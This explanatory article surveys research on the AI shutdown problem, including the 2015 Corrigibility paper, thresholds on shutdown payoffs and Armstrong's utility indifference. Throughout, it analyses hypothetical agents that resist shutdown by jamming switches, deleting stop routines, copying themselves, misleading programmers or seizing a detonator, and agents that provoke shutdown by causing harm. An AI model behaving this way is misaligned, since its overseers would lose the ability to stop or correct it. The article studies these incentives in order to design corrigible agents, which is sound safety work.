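# Failed attempts to make explicitly specified utility maximizers accept shutdown

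## The shutdown problem and the kind of agent it concerns

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable artificial agent that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent or cause the request. Researchers usually picture the request as the press of a button. The problem is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. It took its standard form in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which lists requirements and gives a small mathematical model for testing proposals. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wrote the paper with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. MIRI released it on 18 October 2014 with a short post, *New paper* (2014), and Soares presented it the following January at a workshop on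 AI and ethics at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in Austin, Texas.

The paper concerns explicitly specified agents, whose designers write down the utility function and decision rule themselves. They don't have to train the agent or guess its goals. The four researchers found no utility function that met all their requirements, even though this setup ought to make the problem easy.

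### What the agent does, and why switching it off lowers its score

An expected utility maximizer scores every outcome with a number and picks the action whose probability-weighted average score is highest. The rule that assigns the scores is its utility function. Soares, in a talk at Google that MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron. In outline the broom's program has three lines:

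1. Score an outcome 1 if the cauldron ends up full and 0 if it does not.
2. For each available action, compute the average score, weighting each outcome by its probability given that action.
3. Take the action with the highest average.

Nearly all the engineering is in the second and third lines, since most AI research is about predicting consequences and searching through actions, but the logic is simple. Suppose the broom always fills the cauldron unless someone switches it off first, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will. Going straight to work then has an expected score of 0.90. Suppose the broom could also jam the switch before starting. Jamming cuts the chance of a switch-off to 1 per cent but uses up time, so that even an uninterrupted broom now fails 4 per cent of the time. The expected score for jamming is 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95, so the third line selects it.

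Nothing in the program mentions survival. Switching the broom off matters only because it stops the broom from filling the cauldron. If the broom could fill the cauldron more reliably by smashing itself to pieces, the same three lines would select that action.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about a chess-playing robot at a conference in March 2008, and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning and explain it to friends, while some people at his lectures had stood up red in the face to dispute it. The *Shutdown problem* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment, gives the version with a machine that fetches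 coffee.

Besides jamming its switch, such an agent might build copies of itself. In a talk at Stanford, which MIRI published as *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky illustrated this with the moment in the film when many brooms are carrying water. Copies make a full cauldron more likely, because they carry on if something happens to the original. The agent could build them for this reason alone, without any drive to reproduce.

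Omohundro and Yudkowsky both justified studying utility maximizers with the standard argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in a circle and end up where it began, with less money. Theorems going back to the 1940s show that an agent which avoids this and related kinds of self-defeating choice behaves as if it maximized the expectation of some utility function. Whether future AI systems will fit that description is open to dispute, and a MIRI research note, *Corrigibility in AI systems*, calls utility maximization itself part of the problem. The 2015 version of the shutdown problem does not depend on settling this dispute, because the designers stipulate that the agent is a maximizer and ask what utility function to give it.

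### How far "almost any goal" can be taken

Soares and colleagues wrote that almost any utility function gives its maximizer an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. One exception is a function that assigns its highest score to being switched off. It is safer to say that the incentive exists whenever the agent expects a higher score from running than from being stopped, and can make a stop less likely without losing more expected score than it gains.

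A later theorem formalizes the "almost". In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) modelled an agent that moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. They asked how the best course of action changes when the same rewards are assigned to the states in a different order. For example, suppose the agent cares only about which of three final states it ends up in, one of them is "off", and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign these rewards, and "off" gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on. The same asymmetry appears if each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The "off" state is then worth 1/2 on average, while being able to choose the better of the other two is worth 2/3. "Most" in the theorem refers to this sort of count over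 reordered rewards.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the count reveals much about real agents. An agent maximizes the values it has, not reshuffled versions of them, so the fact that most reshufflings disfavour shutdown does not settle what a given agent will do. He also shows that the result depends heavily on how we define the states. If we replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering the network and never leaving. Either we could then disarm dangerous agents by offering them access to this network, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states was also a poor guide in the original shutdown argument.

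This is a good objection to predictions about agents whose goals nobody has chosen, but it is weaker against claims about explicitly specified agents. Their designers write one particular function, and for goals such as filling a cauldron or winning at chess, the incentive to avoid shutdown follows from arithmetic on that function, without counting alternative functions. Thorstad also mainly targets a further step, from avoiding shutdown to seizing enough power to disempower humanity, and the shutdown problem does not rely on that step.

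### Why a built-in stop routine does not settle the matter

A programmer would naturally add code that halts the machine when someone presses the button, whatever its utility function. This works for simple systems, and Soares and colleagues agreed that it is straightforward. Difficulties start once the agent can consider disabling the code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other machines without a button.

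Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains what goes wrong with the added code. A program that explicitly represents a goal and is well suited to achieving it has no reason to rewrite itself, a property that Arbital calls reflective consistency. If a stop routine is added and the goal is left unchanged, the program still searches for ways to fill cauldrons, but one of its own parts will, with some probability, stop the filling. If the search covers edits to the program, and the agent correctly predicts what the stop routine does, then deleting the routine is an available action with a good expected score. The broom that gained five points by jamming a switch would gain more by deleting a few lines of code, which takes almost no time.

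Code that replaces an agent's goal with another when a button is pressed has the same weakness. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page in the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an agent that reads its own documentation and finds this code. Until the button is pressed, the agent still ranks actions by its first goal, and the code makes that goal less likely to be achieved.

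Designers could deny the agent access to its code, but Omohundro, in his 2008 talk, expected a capable agent to treat that barrier as one more problem to solve. He also considered building in an aversion to self-modification, and answered that the agent might construct a second program to do the modified computations for it. These claims are about very capable agents. A machine that cannot model its own workings, or cannot alter them, will stop when the stop routine runs. For an agent that can do both, the designers need a utility function that ranks keeping the stop routine above removing it. Arbital goes further and says the agent should write the routine itself if it finds the routine missing.

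### Corrigibility and the five requirements

Soares and colleagues approached shutdown as the simplest case of something broader. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by the people responsible for it. (The word was Robert Miles's suggestion, from May 2014.) Their definition has four parts:

- The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
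- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any new agents it creates must therefore be corrigible too.

The definition covers far more than anyone knew how to formalize, deception above all. The authors therefore narrowed the question to a single button. Shutting a system down is a crude form of correction, but it raises most of the same difficulties: the agent has a motive to resist, it may influence the people who decide, and it may build things that outlast it. They asked for a utility function U that meets at least five requirements:

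1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the pressing in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N, the normal utility function, which is the designers' statement of the task.

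A subagent here is any program, machine or successor that the agent builds or starts. The second and third requirements together rule out button manipulation, meaning any action the agent takes because it raises or lowers the probability of a press. Without the fifth, the problem would be trivial, because a machine that switches itself off as soon as it starts would meet the other four.

All five requirements concern the agent's incentives, so a broom that would jam its switch if it had arms fails the second requirement even though the switch is safe. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, later gave philosophers a shorter version with three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This version has no separate condition on subagents, which cause much of the trouble in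 the 2015 paper.

### The case against penalizing resistance

Before doing any mathematics, Soares and colleagues considered and rejected the idea of subtracting points from an agent's score for jamming its shutdown switch, deceiving the programmers, or building machines without shutdown buttons. The penalties would be meant to keep jamming the switch from scoring too well.

In the broom example, working normally has an expected score of 0.90 and jamming the switch 0.95. A penalty of 1 for jamming lowers the second score to −0.05, so the broom leaves the switch alone. But the broom might also be able to wait and work at night, when its owner is asleep and unlikely to reach the switch, for an expected score of 0.93. If the designers didn't think to penalize this, the third line of the program now selects it. They can add night work to the list of penalized actions, but the search will then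 move on to the next-best method they left out. The penalty changes which method of avoiding shutdown scores highest, but an uninterrupted run is still worth as much as before.

The paper applies the argument to deception. Suppose an agent maximizes U and believes its programmers meant to give it a different function, U\*. If they discover the mistake, they may replace U, which is bad by the standard of U, so the agent benefits if they keep believing that U and U\* are the same. A penalty for deception covers only what the designers defined as deception, so the agent still benefits from finding some exotic way of influencing the programmers' beliefs that falls outside the definition.

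The authors' second objection applies even if the list has no gaps. They argued that it is a bad idea to run a program that searches for ways to defeat its operators, even if one is confident that the search will fail. They compared penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Soares repeated the point in the Google talk and added that there are better uses for the computing time.

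None of this is proved, and the authors write only that penalties "appear" to them "generally unsatisfactory". The first objection is strong against lists of forbidden methods when the agent is better than its designers at thinking of methods. It is much weaker against a change to the utility function that removes the gain from interfering, which is the kind of change the authors looked for. They also considered making the agent uncertain about its own goal, an idea other researchers later developed, but set it aside as unlikely to lead to a general solution.

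### The three-step model

The authors needed a setting small enough for proofs so that they could compare candidate functions. They called their constructions toy models and said twice that they did not expect anyone to attach literal buttons to real agents by these methods. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* compares the exercise to a textbook problem about a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless plane, because someone who cannot solve that problem will not do better with a real slope.

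The model has three steps. First, the agent takes an action, a₁, from a finite set. Then the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, o, which reveals whether they pressed it and may reveal other things. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂, and the episode ends. The agent assigns a probability, p(o; a₁), to each observation that might follow each first action. The utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the complete sequence.

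The agent chooses by working backward. For each first action and each observation, it finds the second action that would score highest at that point:

A₂(a₁, o) = the a₂ that maximizes U(a₁, o, a₂).

It then evaluates each first action on the assumption that it will follow up in this way, and takes the one with the highest expected score:

A₁ = the a₁ that maximizes Σₒ p(o; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)).

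The model allows for manipulation because the probability of a press depends on a₁. The agent can prefer a first action for its effect on that probability as well as for the work it gets done. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal walkthrough of the paper, derives the main results from a gambler choosing among bets at a casino, without any special theory of buttons.

U is built from two functions. The first, U_N, is described in the paper as an initial attempt to specify the programmers' goals, possibly flawed and therefore untrusted. The second, U_S, is the shutdown utility function, which rewards shutting down safely. The designers have written down both functions and know the decision rule, which consists of the two lines above. The analysis also takes the agent's probabilities p as given. These assumptions are generous to the designers. The paper itself calls the assumption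 of a ready-made U_S unrealistic, because defining safe shutdown is a hard problem of its own.

The designers don't know whether U_N is right. If they did, they would have little need for a shutdown button. They also don't know in advance what U_N will lead the agent to do, because finding out would require carrying out the agent's search over actions, and the agent may be much better at that search than they are. When they build the agent, they may not even know how much utility it can expect under U_N, and that amount can vary widely once the agent is running.

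Suppose the designers skip the combining and set U equal to U_N. The broom first fetches a large or a small bucket, then observes whether the button has been pressed, and then pours or halts. Pouring from the large bucket scores 10, pouring from the small one 6, and halting 0, whatever the state of the button. The large bucket is noisier, so the chance of a press is 30 per cent with it and 10 per cent with the small one. Pouring scores more than halting whether or not the button is pressed, so the large bucket is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, and the small one 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6. The broom therefore fetches the large bucket and pours even if its owner presses the button.

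In this model, a press only sends the agent a signal. It does not cut the power, as the switch did in the earlier example, and U alone determines whether the agent acts on the signal. The U_N-maximizer ignores it and so fails the first requirement. It satisfies the second and third because it has no reason to prevent or cause a press that changes nothing. The motive to interfere arises only when the designers make U follow U_S after a press and U_N otherwise. They then have to decide how much utility U_S should assign to a proper shutdown.

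## Why a fixed payoff for shutting down makes the agent fight over the button

The simplest choice is a constant. Soares and colleagues first considered a function that scores outcomes by U_N if nobody presses the button, and otherwise pays the agent a fixed amount, c, for shutting down:

- If nobody has pressed the button, U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂).
- If someone has pressed it and a₂ is a shutdown, U(a₁, o, a₂) = c.
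- If someone has pressed it and a₂ is anything else, U(a₁, o, a₂) is some constant lower than c.

In this version, the observation o reveals only whether anyone pressed the button. The construction meets the first requirement. The broom that kept pouring after a press would now halt, because halting scores c and pouring scores less. This holds for any c, as long as the payoff in the third line stays below it.

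The size of c starts to matter one step earlier, when the agent picks a₁. A utility function on its own has no fixed zero or unit, so designers can add 100 to all its scores, or double them, and its maximizer will choose exactly as before. They lose that freedom when they join two functions, because the agent then compares scores from one with scores from the other. If they added 100 to every score in U_N without changing c, the agent would lose 100 more points from a press than it did before.

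### Three actions and two thresholds

Suppose an agent has three possible first actions. If it just does its job, the chance that somebody presses the button is 0.5, and its work will be worth 10 according to U_N if nobody does. It could instead put some effort into preventing a press, for instance by giving the programmers a misleadingly cheerful report. That lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, but the work is then worth only 9. Or it could put the same effort into provoking a press, which raises the chance to 0.9 and also leaves the work worth 9. The expected score of an action is (1 − p) × v + p × c, where p is the chance of a press, v is the value of the work if the button stays unpressed, and c is the fixed payoff for shutting down.

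| First action | Worth if unpressed | Chance of a press | Expected score | c = 5 | c = 9 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Prevention | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Provocation | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c | 5.4 | 9.0 | 11.7 |

Prevention beats the default when 8.1 + 0.1c exceeds 5 + 0.5c, that is, when c is below 7.75. Provocation beats the default when 0.9 + 0.9c exceeds 5 + 0.5c, that is, when c is above 10.25. Between those values, the agent leaves the button alone and does its work.

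Soares and colleagues proved that such thresholds exist in general. Let v_N(a) be the value of a first action a under U_N if nobody presses the button, p(Pr; a) the chance that someone presses it after that action, and E[U; a] the action's expected score. Let a\* be the default action.

Theorem 1 compares an action a\* with an action a⁻ that has a lower value if the button is not pressed (v_N(a⁻) < v_N(a\*)) but makes a press less likely (p(Pr; a⁻) < p(Pr; a\*)). If the fixed shutdown payoff c is below some threshold ζ, then a⁻ has the higher expected utility (E[U; a⁻] > E[U; a\*]).

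Theorem 2 compares an action a\* with an action a⁺ that has a lower v_N but makes a button press more likely, so v_N(a⁺) < v_N(a\*) and p(Pr; a⁺) > p(Pr; a\*). If the fixed payoff c is above some threshold ζ′, the agent prefers a⁺, because E[U; a⁺] > E[U; a\*].

The proof of Theorem 1 takes a few lines of algebra. Let the default be worth v with a chance p of a press. Let prevention be worth v − k, where k is its cost, and let it cut the chance of a press by d. Subtract one expected score from the other:

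E[U; a⁻] − E[U; a\*] = (1 − p + d)(v − k) + (p − d)c − (1 − p)v − pc
= d(v − c) − (1 − p + d)k.

The first term is the gain from moving an amount d of probability out of the case that pays c and into the case that pays v. The second is the cost k, multiplied by the chance that the button stays unpressed. The difference is positive exactly when

c < v − (1 − p + d)k / d,

and the right-hand side is ζ. With the numbers in the table it is 10 − 0.9 × 1 / 0.4, or 7.75. The same steps for an action that raises the chance of a press by d give a threshold for provocation of v + (1 − p − d)k / d, here 10 + 0.1 × 1 / 0.4, or 10.25.

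Theorem 1 guarantees that a threshold exists, but it may lie far below any payoff the designers would consider. For the broom that chose between a noisy large bucket and a quiet small one, the threshold is −8, so with c = 0 the broom would still fetch the large bucket. Penalizing prevention inside U_N raises k and so lowers ζ, but a low enough c still makes resistance worthwhile.

The safe values in the table range from 2.25 below the value of the default action to only 0.25 above it. The range is lopsided because the agent loses utility from manipulation only if the button stays unpressed. After a press, it receives c however badly the work was going. An agent that prevents presses will therefore probably take the loss, while one that provokes them probably won't.

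Now suppose manipulation gets easier, so that prevention and provocation each reduce the value of the work by 0.1 instead of 1, leaving it at 9.9. The thresholds move to 9.775 and 10.025, and the safe range shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.25. Soares and colleagues remarked in a footnote that an approximate c may be good enough if manipulation is hard, but that c must be closer to the exact value as manipulation gets easier. This is worrying because a more capable agent would probably find easier ways to influence people. It would probably also have more ways to choose from, and c has to fall inside the safe range for every one of them.

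### The same result without a button

Nothing in the algebra is peculiar to shutdown. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, described a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. One reward function penalizes it when a human check catches a wrong decision about a wristband, and also whenever it asks for identification. A robot with only this reward gives wristbands to the people who look old enough. A second function rewards it for serving people who have wristbands and penalizes it for serving those who don't, and a robot with only that reward serves the right people. Add the two together and the robot gives everybody a wristband, because it can then sell more drinks. Human checks are rare, so the expected penalty is tiny. Each function works alone, but in the sum the second makes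 it profitable to bring about the condition on which it pays. (Thornley later proved more general theorems about preventing and causing a press, which do not assume a constant payoff.)

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied a parallel case in idealized learning agents. In their model, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1, and they interpreted the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. A dead agent collects no further rewards, so death has a value of 0 by default. They proved that an agent that knows its environment will avoid an action certain to kill it if its other rewards are positive, and will take such an action if they are negative. Moving the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to reverse its behaviour. Whether 0 is a neutral payoff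 for being switched off therefore depends on what else the agent can get.

### Why provocation may be the more dangerous error

The agent resists being switched off if the fixed payoff c is too low, and wants to be switched off if c is too high. Wanting to be switched off would often be harmless if the agent could reach the button. If it can't, it needs people to press the button for it. People keep a shutdown button to press when the system behaves badly, so the agent can get them to press it by behaving badly. Soares and colleagues warned that it might do harm on purpose to convince its programmers. Arbital likewise treats an agent that motivates its programmers to press the button as more worrying than one that builds a robotic arm to press it.

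A constant payoff can also make the agent prefer a destructive provocation to a mild one. Suppose c is 12 and the table has a fourth action, so destructive that U_N scores it at −100 and so alarming that the chance of a press is 99.9 per cent. Its expected score is 0.001 × (−100) + 0.999 × 12, or about 11.89, which beats the default's 11 and the milder provocation's 11.7. The −100 counts only in the one case in a thousand where nobody presses the button. In the other 999, the agent gets 12 whatever it did beforehand. A constant U_S can't penalize earlier harm, though a more elaborate one could.

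It is debatable whether provoking a press is a worse error than preventing one. An agent that provokes a press ends up switched off, whereas one that prevents it goes on pursuing a goal that may be wrong. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. They consider manipulation a less serious problem than the 2015 paper does, partly because designers can correct the agent's surroundings after each failure and try again. That is reasonable for an agent that makes disturbing pictures until someone turns it off, but it helps little if the first provocation is a catastrophe. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), which discusses a similar proposal, includes the concern that an AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world.

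### Actions that change the odds innocently

Soares and colleagues state explicitly that the conditions in the two theorems do not define manipulation. An agent might put extra effort into ensuring that a machine it builds will obey shutdown commands. The programmers notice, trust the agent more, and become less likely to press the button. The agent gives something up and makes a press less likely, so its action fits Theorem 1, yet this is exactly the behaviour needed to meet the fourth requirement. Other actions are manipulative but do not fit either set of conditions.

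An agent can also raise the odds of a button press innocently, for example by reporting a fault it finds in itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) entirely drops the requirement that an agent not cause shutdown requests, on the ground that it may be desirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

This is a fair complaint about the third requirement, but a badly chosen c still gives the agent a reason to misreport faults. With c = 12, the agent in the table gains from reporting a fault whether or not there is one, and with c = 5, it gains from hiding a real fault. In both cases, its payoff depends on how the report affects the button, not on whether the report is true.

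### Setting c to the most that U_N can yield

Since the two errors pull in opposite directions, there ought to be a value in the middle that avoids both. Soares and colleagues chose the highest score available under U_N when nobody presses the button:

c = the maximum of U_N(a₁, unpressed, a₂) over all a₁ and a₂.

In the example, the payoff for shutting down is 10. The default action then scores 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. The expected score of any other first action is an average of 10 and something no higher than 10, so it can't do better. The agent therefore won't give up even a little of its score to change the chance of a press.

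An action certain to cause a press can still tie with the best action, because it scores exactly c, which is 10. This holds however wasteful or destructive the action is by the standard of U_N, because U_N counts only if the button is not pressed. The agent has no incentive to choose such an action, so the third requirement holds as written, but it has no incentive to avoid it either, and a rule that takes the highest-scoring action does not settle ties. Lowering c to 9.9 breaks the tie in favor of the default, which then scores 9.95, while the certain press scores 9.9. However, an action that prevents the press as effectively as the one in the table then becomes worthwhile if it sacrifices less than about 0.044 in utility.

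Making the two maximum scores equal is also not enough. In the Stanford talk published by MIRI, Yudkowsky considered a robot that gets 1 for a full cauldron if the button is off and 1 for suspending itself if the button is on. The robot can never be quite sure that the cauldron will be full, while suspending itself is easy, so it expects a higher score if the button is pressed and has a reason to "troll" the programmers into pressing it. If suspending itself looked risky, it would try to stop them instead. Soares made the same point in MIRI's record of his Google talk, where he said that whether the robot tries to cause or prevent a press depends on which task looks easier. So c has to match the score the agent *expects* to achieve under U_N, allowing for its chances of failure. In the paper's simplified model, the press is the only uncertainty, so this difference does not arise.

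### Why the right constant does not stay right

Designers have to pick c when they build the agent, but what the agent can achieve under U_N changes afterwards. Soares and colleagues gave the example of an agent that wins the lottery. Suppose c is 10 and the win doubles the value of the default action to 20, with prevention worth 19. The default now has an expected score of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, and prevention 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 10 = 18.1, so the agent starts to guard against a press. Suppose instead that a loss leaves the default worth 4 and provocation 3. The default then scores 7 and provocation 9.3, so the agent tries to get itself switched off.

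Suppose the constant is 10. By the earlier thresholds, if manipulation lowers the agent's utility by 1, the agent leaves the button alone as long as its best work is worth between 9.75 and 12.25. If manipulation lowers its utility by only 0.1, the limits are 9.975 and 10.225, and a setback of half a per cent is enough for the agent to gain from provocation.

The agent can start to care about the button just by learning something, without winning or losing anything. In *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a casino attendant secretly tosses a coin and puts $100 in a blue box if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The gambler gets the blue box unless someone presses a button within five minutes, in which case he gets a red box containing $50. At first the boxes are worth the same to him, because the blue box holds $50 on average. Then the attendant uncovers the coin. If it shows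 tails, the gambler wants the button pressed, and if it shows heads, he wants to keep everyone away from it. The contents of the boxes have not changed, but he no longer values the blue box at $50.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows this balance shifting in a simulation where an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and loses it 2 points afterwards. The agent can also make electric cars, and in any step it can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, the public would press the button at the end of step 6. The button changes the agent's goal rather than shutting it down, but the incentives are the same.

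Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the button press. Each act of lobbying moved the press by 0.6 of a step. At 1.5 points a car, the agent lobbied five times to delay the press, which came at the end of step 9. At 2.5 points, it lobbied twice for an earlier press, which came at the end of step 5. Of the seven values he tried, only 2.0 points, the same reward a petrol car earned before the press, produced no lobbying.

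Letting people set the payoff when they press the button could avoid the need to predict the balance, but Holtman pointed out that the agent would then have a reason to lobby over the payoff. The remaining option is to make the agent itself recompute the amount that balances the two cases. This is the idea behind utility indifference.

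## Utility indifference: compensating the agent exactly for being shut down

Utility indifference adjusts the utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not it is shut down. Stuart Armstrong proposed the first version in 2010, and Arbital calls it the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem. Two more versions followed in 2015, one by Armstrong alone and one in *Corrigibility*.

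Armstrong explained the idea with a charity donor in an early post, *Proper value learning through indifference*. The donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Somebody wants her to switch to Oxfam and offers to give £9 a day to the malaria charity in return. Her £10 at Oxfam is worth £1 of malaria work to her, so the £9 exactly makes up her loss, and she has no reason to seek the deal or avoid it.

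Designers can compensate a utility maximizer in utility, by adding points to its score. Armstrong (2017) later pointed out in *Indifference and compensatory rewards* that every indifference method amounts to adding the difference between two expected values. For example, if the agent expects 10 from carrying on with its normal utility function, U_N, and 1 from being shut down, adding 9 points for shutdown makes the two cases equal. The methods differ in which two cases they compare.

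### The detonator and the random event

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first hint of rebellion. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before doing anything suspicious. Armstrong wanted the AI to value being blown up as highly as a successful rebellion. It would then choose the simplest plan for rebelling, which leaves the detonator alone.

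Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to the AI, and a failed takeover or an explosion is worth 0. A takeover that ignores the detonator fails 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. One that also seizes the detonator is more complicated and fails 10 per cent of the time. The person notices every takeover, and the explosives work 99 per cent of the time. Ignoring the detonator has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.95, and seizing it scores 90. If an explosion instead counts for as much as the takeover it interrupts, ignoring the detonator scores 95, so the AI leaves the detonator alone and the person almost certainly destroys the AI.

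This adjustment doesn't make the AI cooperative. Suppose cooperating scores 50 and the AI has no way to reach the detonator. Without the adjustment, the AI cooperates, because rebelling scores only 0.95. With it, rebelling scores 95, so the AI rebels and the person blows it up. The adjustment removes the AI's motive to seize the detonator, but it also stops the detonator from deterring rebellion, so it is worthwhile only if the AI could otherwise get at the detonator.

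Designers can't set the right utility for an explosion by hand, because they would need to know how much utility the AI expects from rebelling. Armstrong remarked that if they knew that, they would immediately set the utility of rebelling to zero or minus infinity. He wanted an adjustment that requires access to the utility function but no understanding of it.

Armstrong's solution was to make the AI indifferent to a random event, X, rather than to the button itself. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the original set-up as a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random event either lets the signal through (X = 1) or blocks it (X = 0). The designers make blocking extremely unlikely, so in practice the button works. They only have to define one random event, which is easier than defining "somebody presses the button" in basic physical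 terms.

The adjustment uses possible worlds, meaning complete courses that history might take. Take all the worlds in which the random event occurs, and put two of them in the same group if they are identical up to that moment. Let h be the history that a group shares. Write E[U_N | h, X = 0] for the average of U_N over the worlds in the group where the signal fails, weighted by their probabilities, and E[U_N | h, X = 1] for the average where it gets through. The new function, U, scores a world w as follows:

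- If the signal fails in w, or the random event never occurs, U(w) = U_N(w).
- If the signal gets through, U(w) = U_N(w) − E[U_N | h, X = 1] + E[U_N | h, X = 0].

In the report's notation, the second line is v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀), where E₁ and E₀ are the two halves of a group E.

With the earlier numbers, every world in which the signal gets through gains 9 points. A world worth 1 under U_N now scores 10, and one worth 3 now scores 12, so their order does not change.

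The proof of indifference takes one line. Averaging the new scores over the worlds where the signal gets through gives

E[U | h, X = 1] = E[U_N | h, X = 1] − E[U_N | h, X = 1] + E[U_N | h, X = 0] = E[U_N | h, X = 0].

The adjustment doesn't change the average over the other half of the group, which was already E[U_N | h, X = 0]. If the signal gets through with probability p, the average over the whole group is p × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10. This is the same for every p, so p doesn't affect the AI's decisions before the event.

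### Why the worlds need sorting, and why the event should be random

The compensation must be calculated separately for each possible history, because a single amount for all worlds would stop balancing the two outcomes once the AI learned something. Suppose the AI will soon get good or bad news, each with a chance of one half. Carrying on is worth 16 after good news and 4 after bad news, so it is worth 10 on average. A shutdown is worth 1 either way. A single compensation of 9 raises the value of a shutdown to 10. The AI then prefers to avoid shutdown after good news, when carrying on is worth 16, and prefers to be shut down after bad news, when carrying on is worth only 4. Calculating the compensation separately gives 15 after good news and 3 after bad news, which keeps the two outcomes equal in both cases. Armstrong wrote in *Utility vs Probability* that the need to keep this balance after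 every possible earlier event explains all the complexity of the method.

Sorting by history also completes the proof. Anything the AI observes before the random event is part of the history, so it rules out either both halves of a group or neither.

This argument requires an event whose outcome the AI can neither predict nor influence, so Armstrong recommended something like a quantum measurement. An AI that studied an ordinary coin toss closely enough could revise the probability of heads, because that probability partly reflects ignorance. The formula would also break down if the AI worked out in advance that the signal could not fail, because it would have to average U_N over worlds with a total probability of zero, which means dividing zero by zero. A quantum measurement keeps both outcomes possible until it happens. Armstrong thought that a coin tossed in a chaotic environment might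 also work.

A constant p also means that the AI doesn't have to distinguish every history from the start. It can assign one compensation term to several histories that it can't yet tell apart and split the term when it learns more, and its earlier calculations will still be correct. Humans with a cruder version of the utility function could check the two averages for any set of histories they can recognize, but they probably couldn't do the full sorting themselves. Armstrong admitted that delegating the sorting to the AI is potentially dangerous.

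He called the adjustment a filter and noted that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, since the second payment is always zero. He expected that an AI rewriting its own goals would replace one filtered function with another, but warned that this isn't guaranteed. For example, the AI might raise the value it places on rebelling in worlds where the random event never occurs.

The compensation also applies only to shutdown by the detonator. If the person holding it could also call the power station to have the AI's power cut, the AI would still have a reason not to alarm them, because it gets no compensation for a power cut.

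### Paying for a change of goal

In the detonator story, the AI keeps a single goal, and the explosives stop it. An agent that must shut itself down safely or adopt a corrected goal needs a second utility function to follow after the signal. Armstrong's 2015 paper allows for this second function. The paper is about agents that learn their values from people and might manipulate what they are taught, which he called motivated value selection.

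He illustrated the danger with an agent evenly divided between two utility functions, one counting cakes and the other counting deaths. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmers which function is correct. Averaging the two functions, it currently values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. If it asks, it expects each answer half the time and will act on the answer it gets, so asking is worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people for a score of 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

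The agent goes wrong by judging its future actions by its present values. Armstrong found that even an agent without this flaw may avoid a question if it can foresee an inconvenient answer. It would have no motive to do so if, given any fact, no action could change the probability it expects to assign to each utility function. Armstrong worked out this condition but didn't know how to build an agent that satisfied it, and he suspected it might be too strong. He turned to indifference as a "more rough and ready" method.

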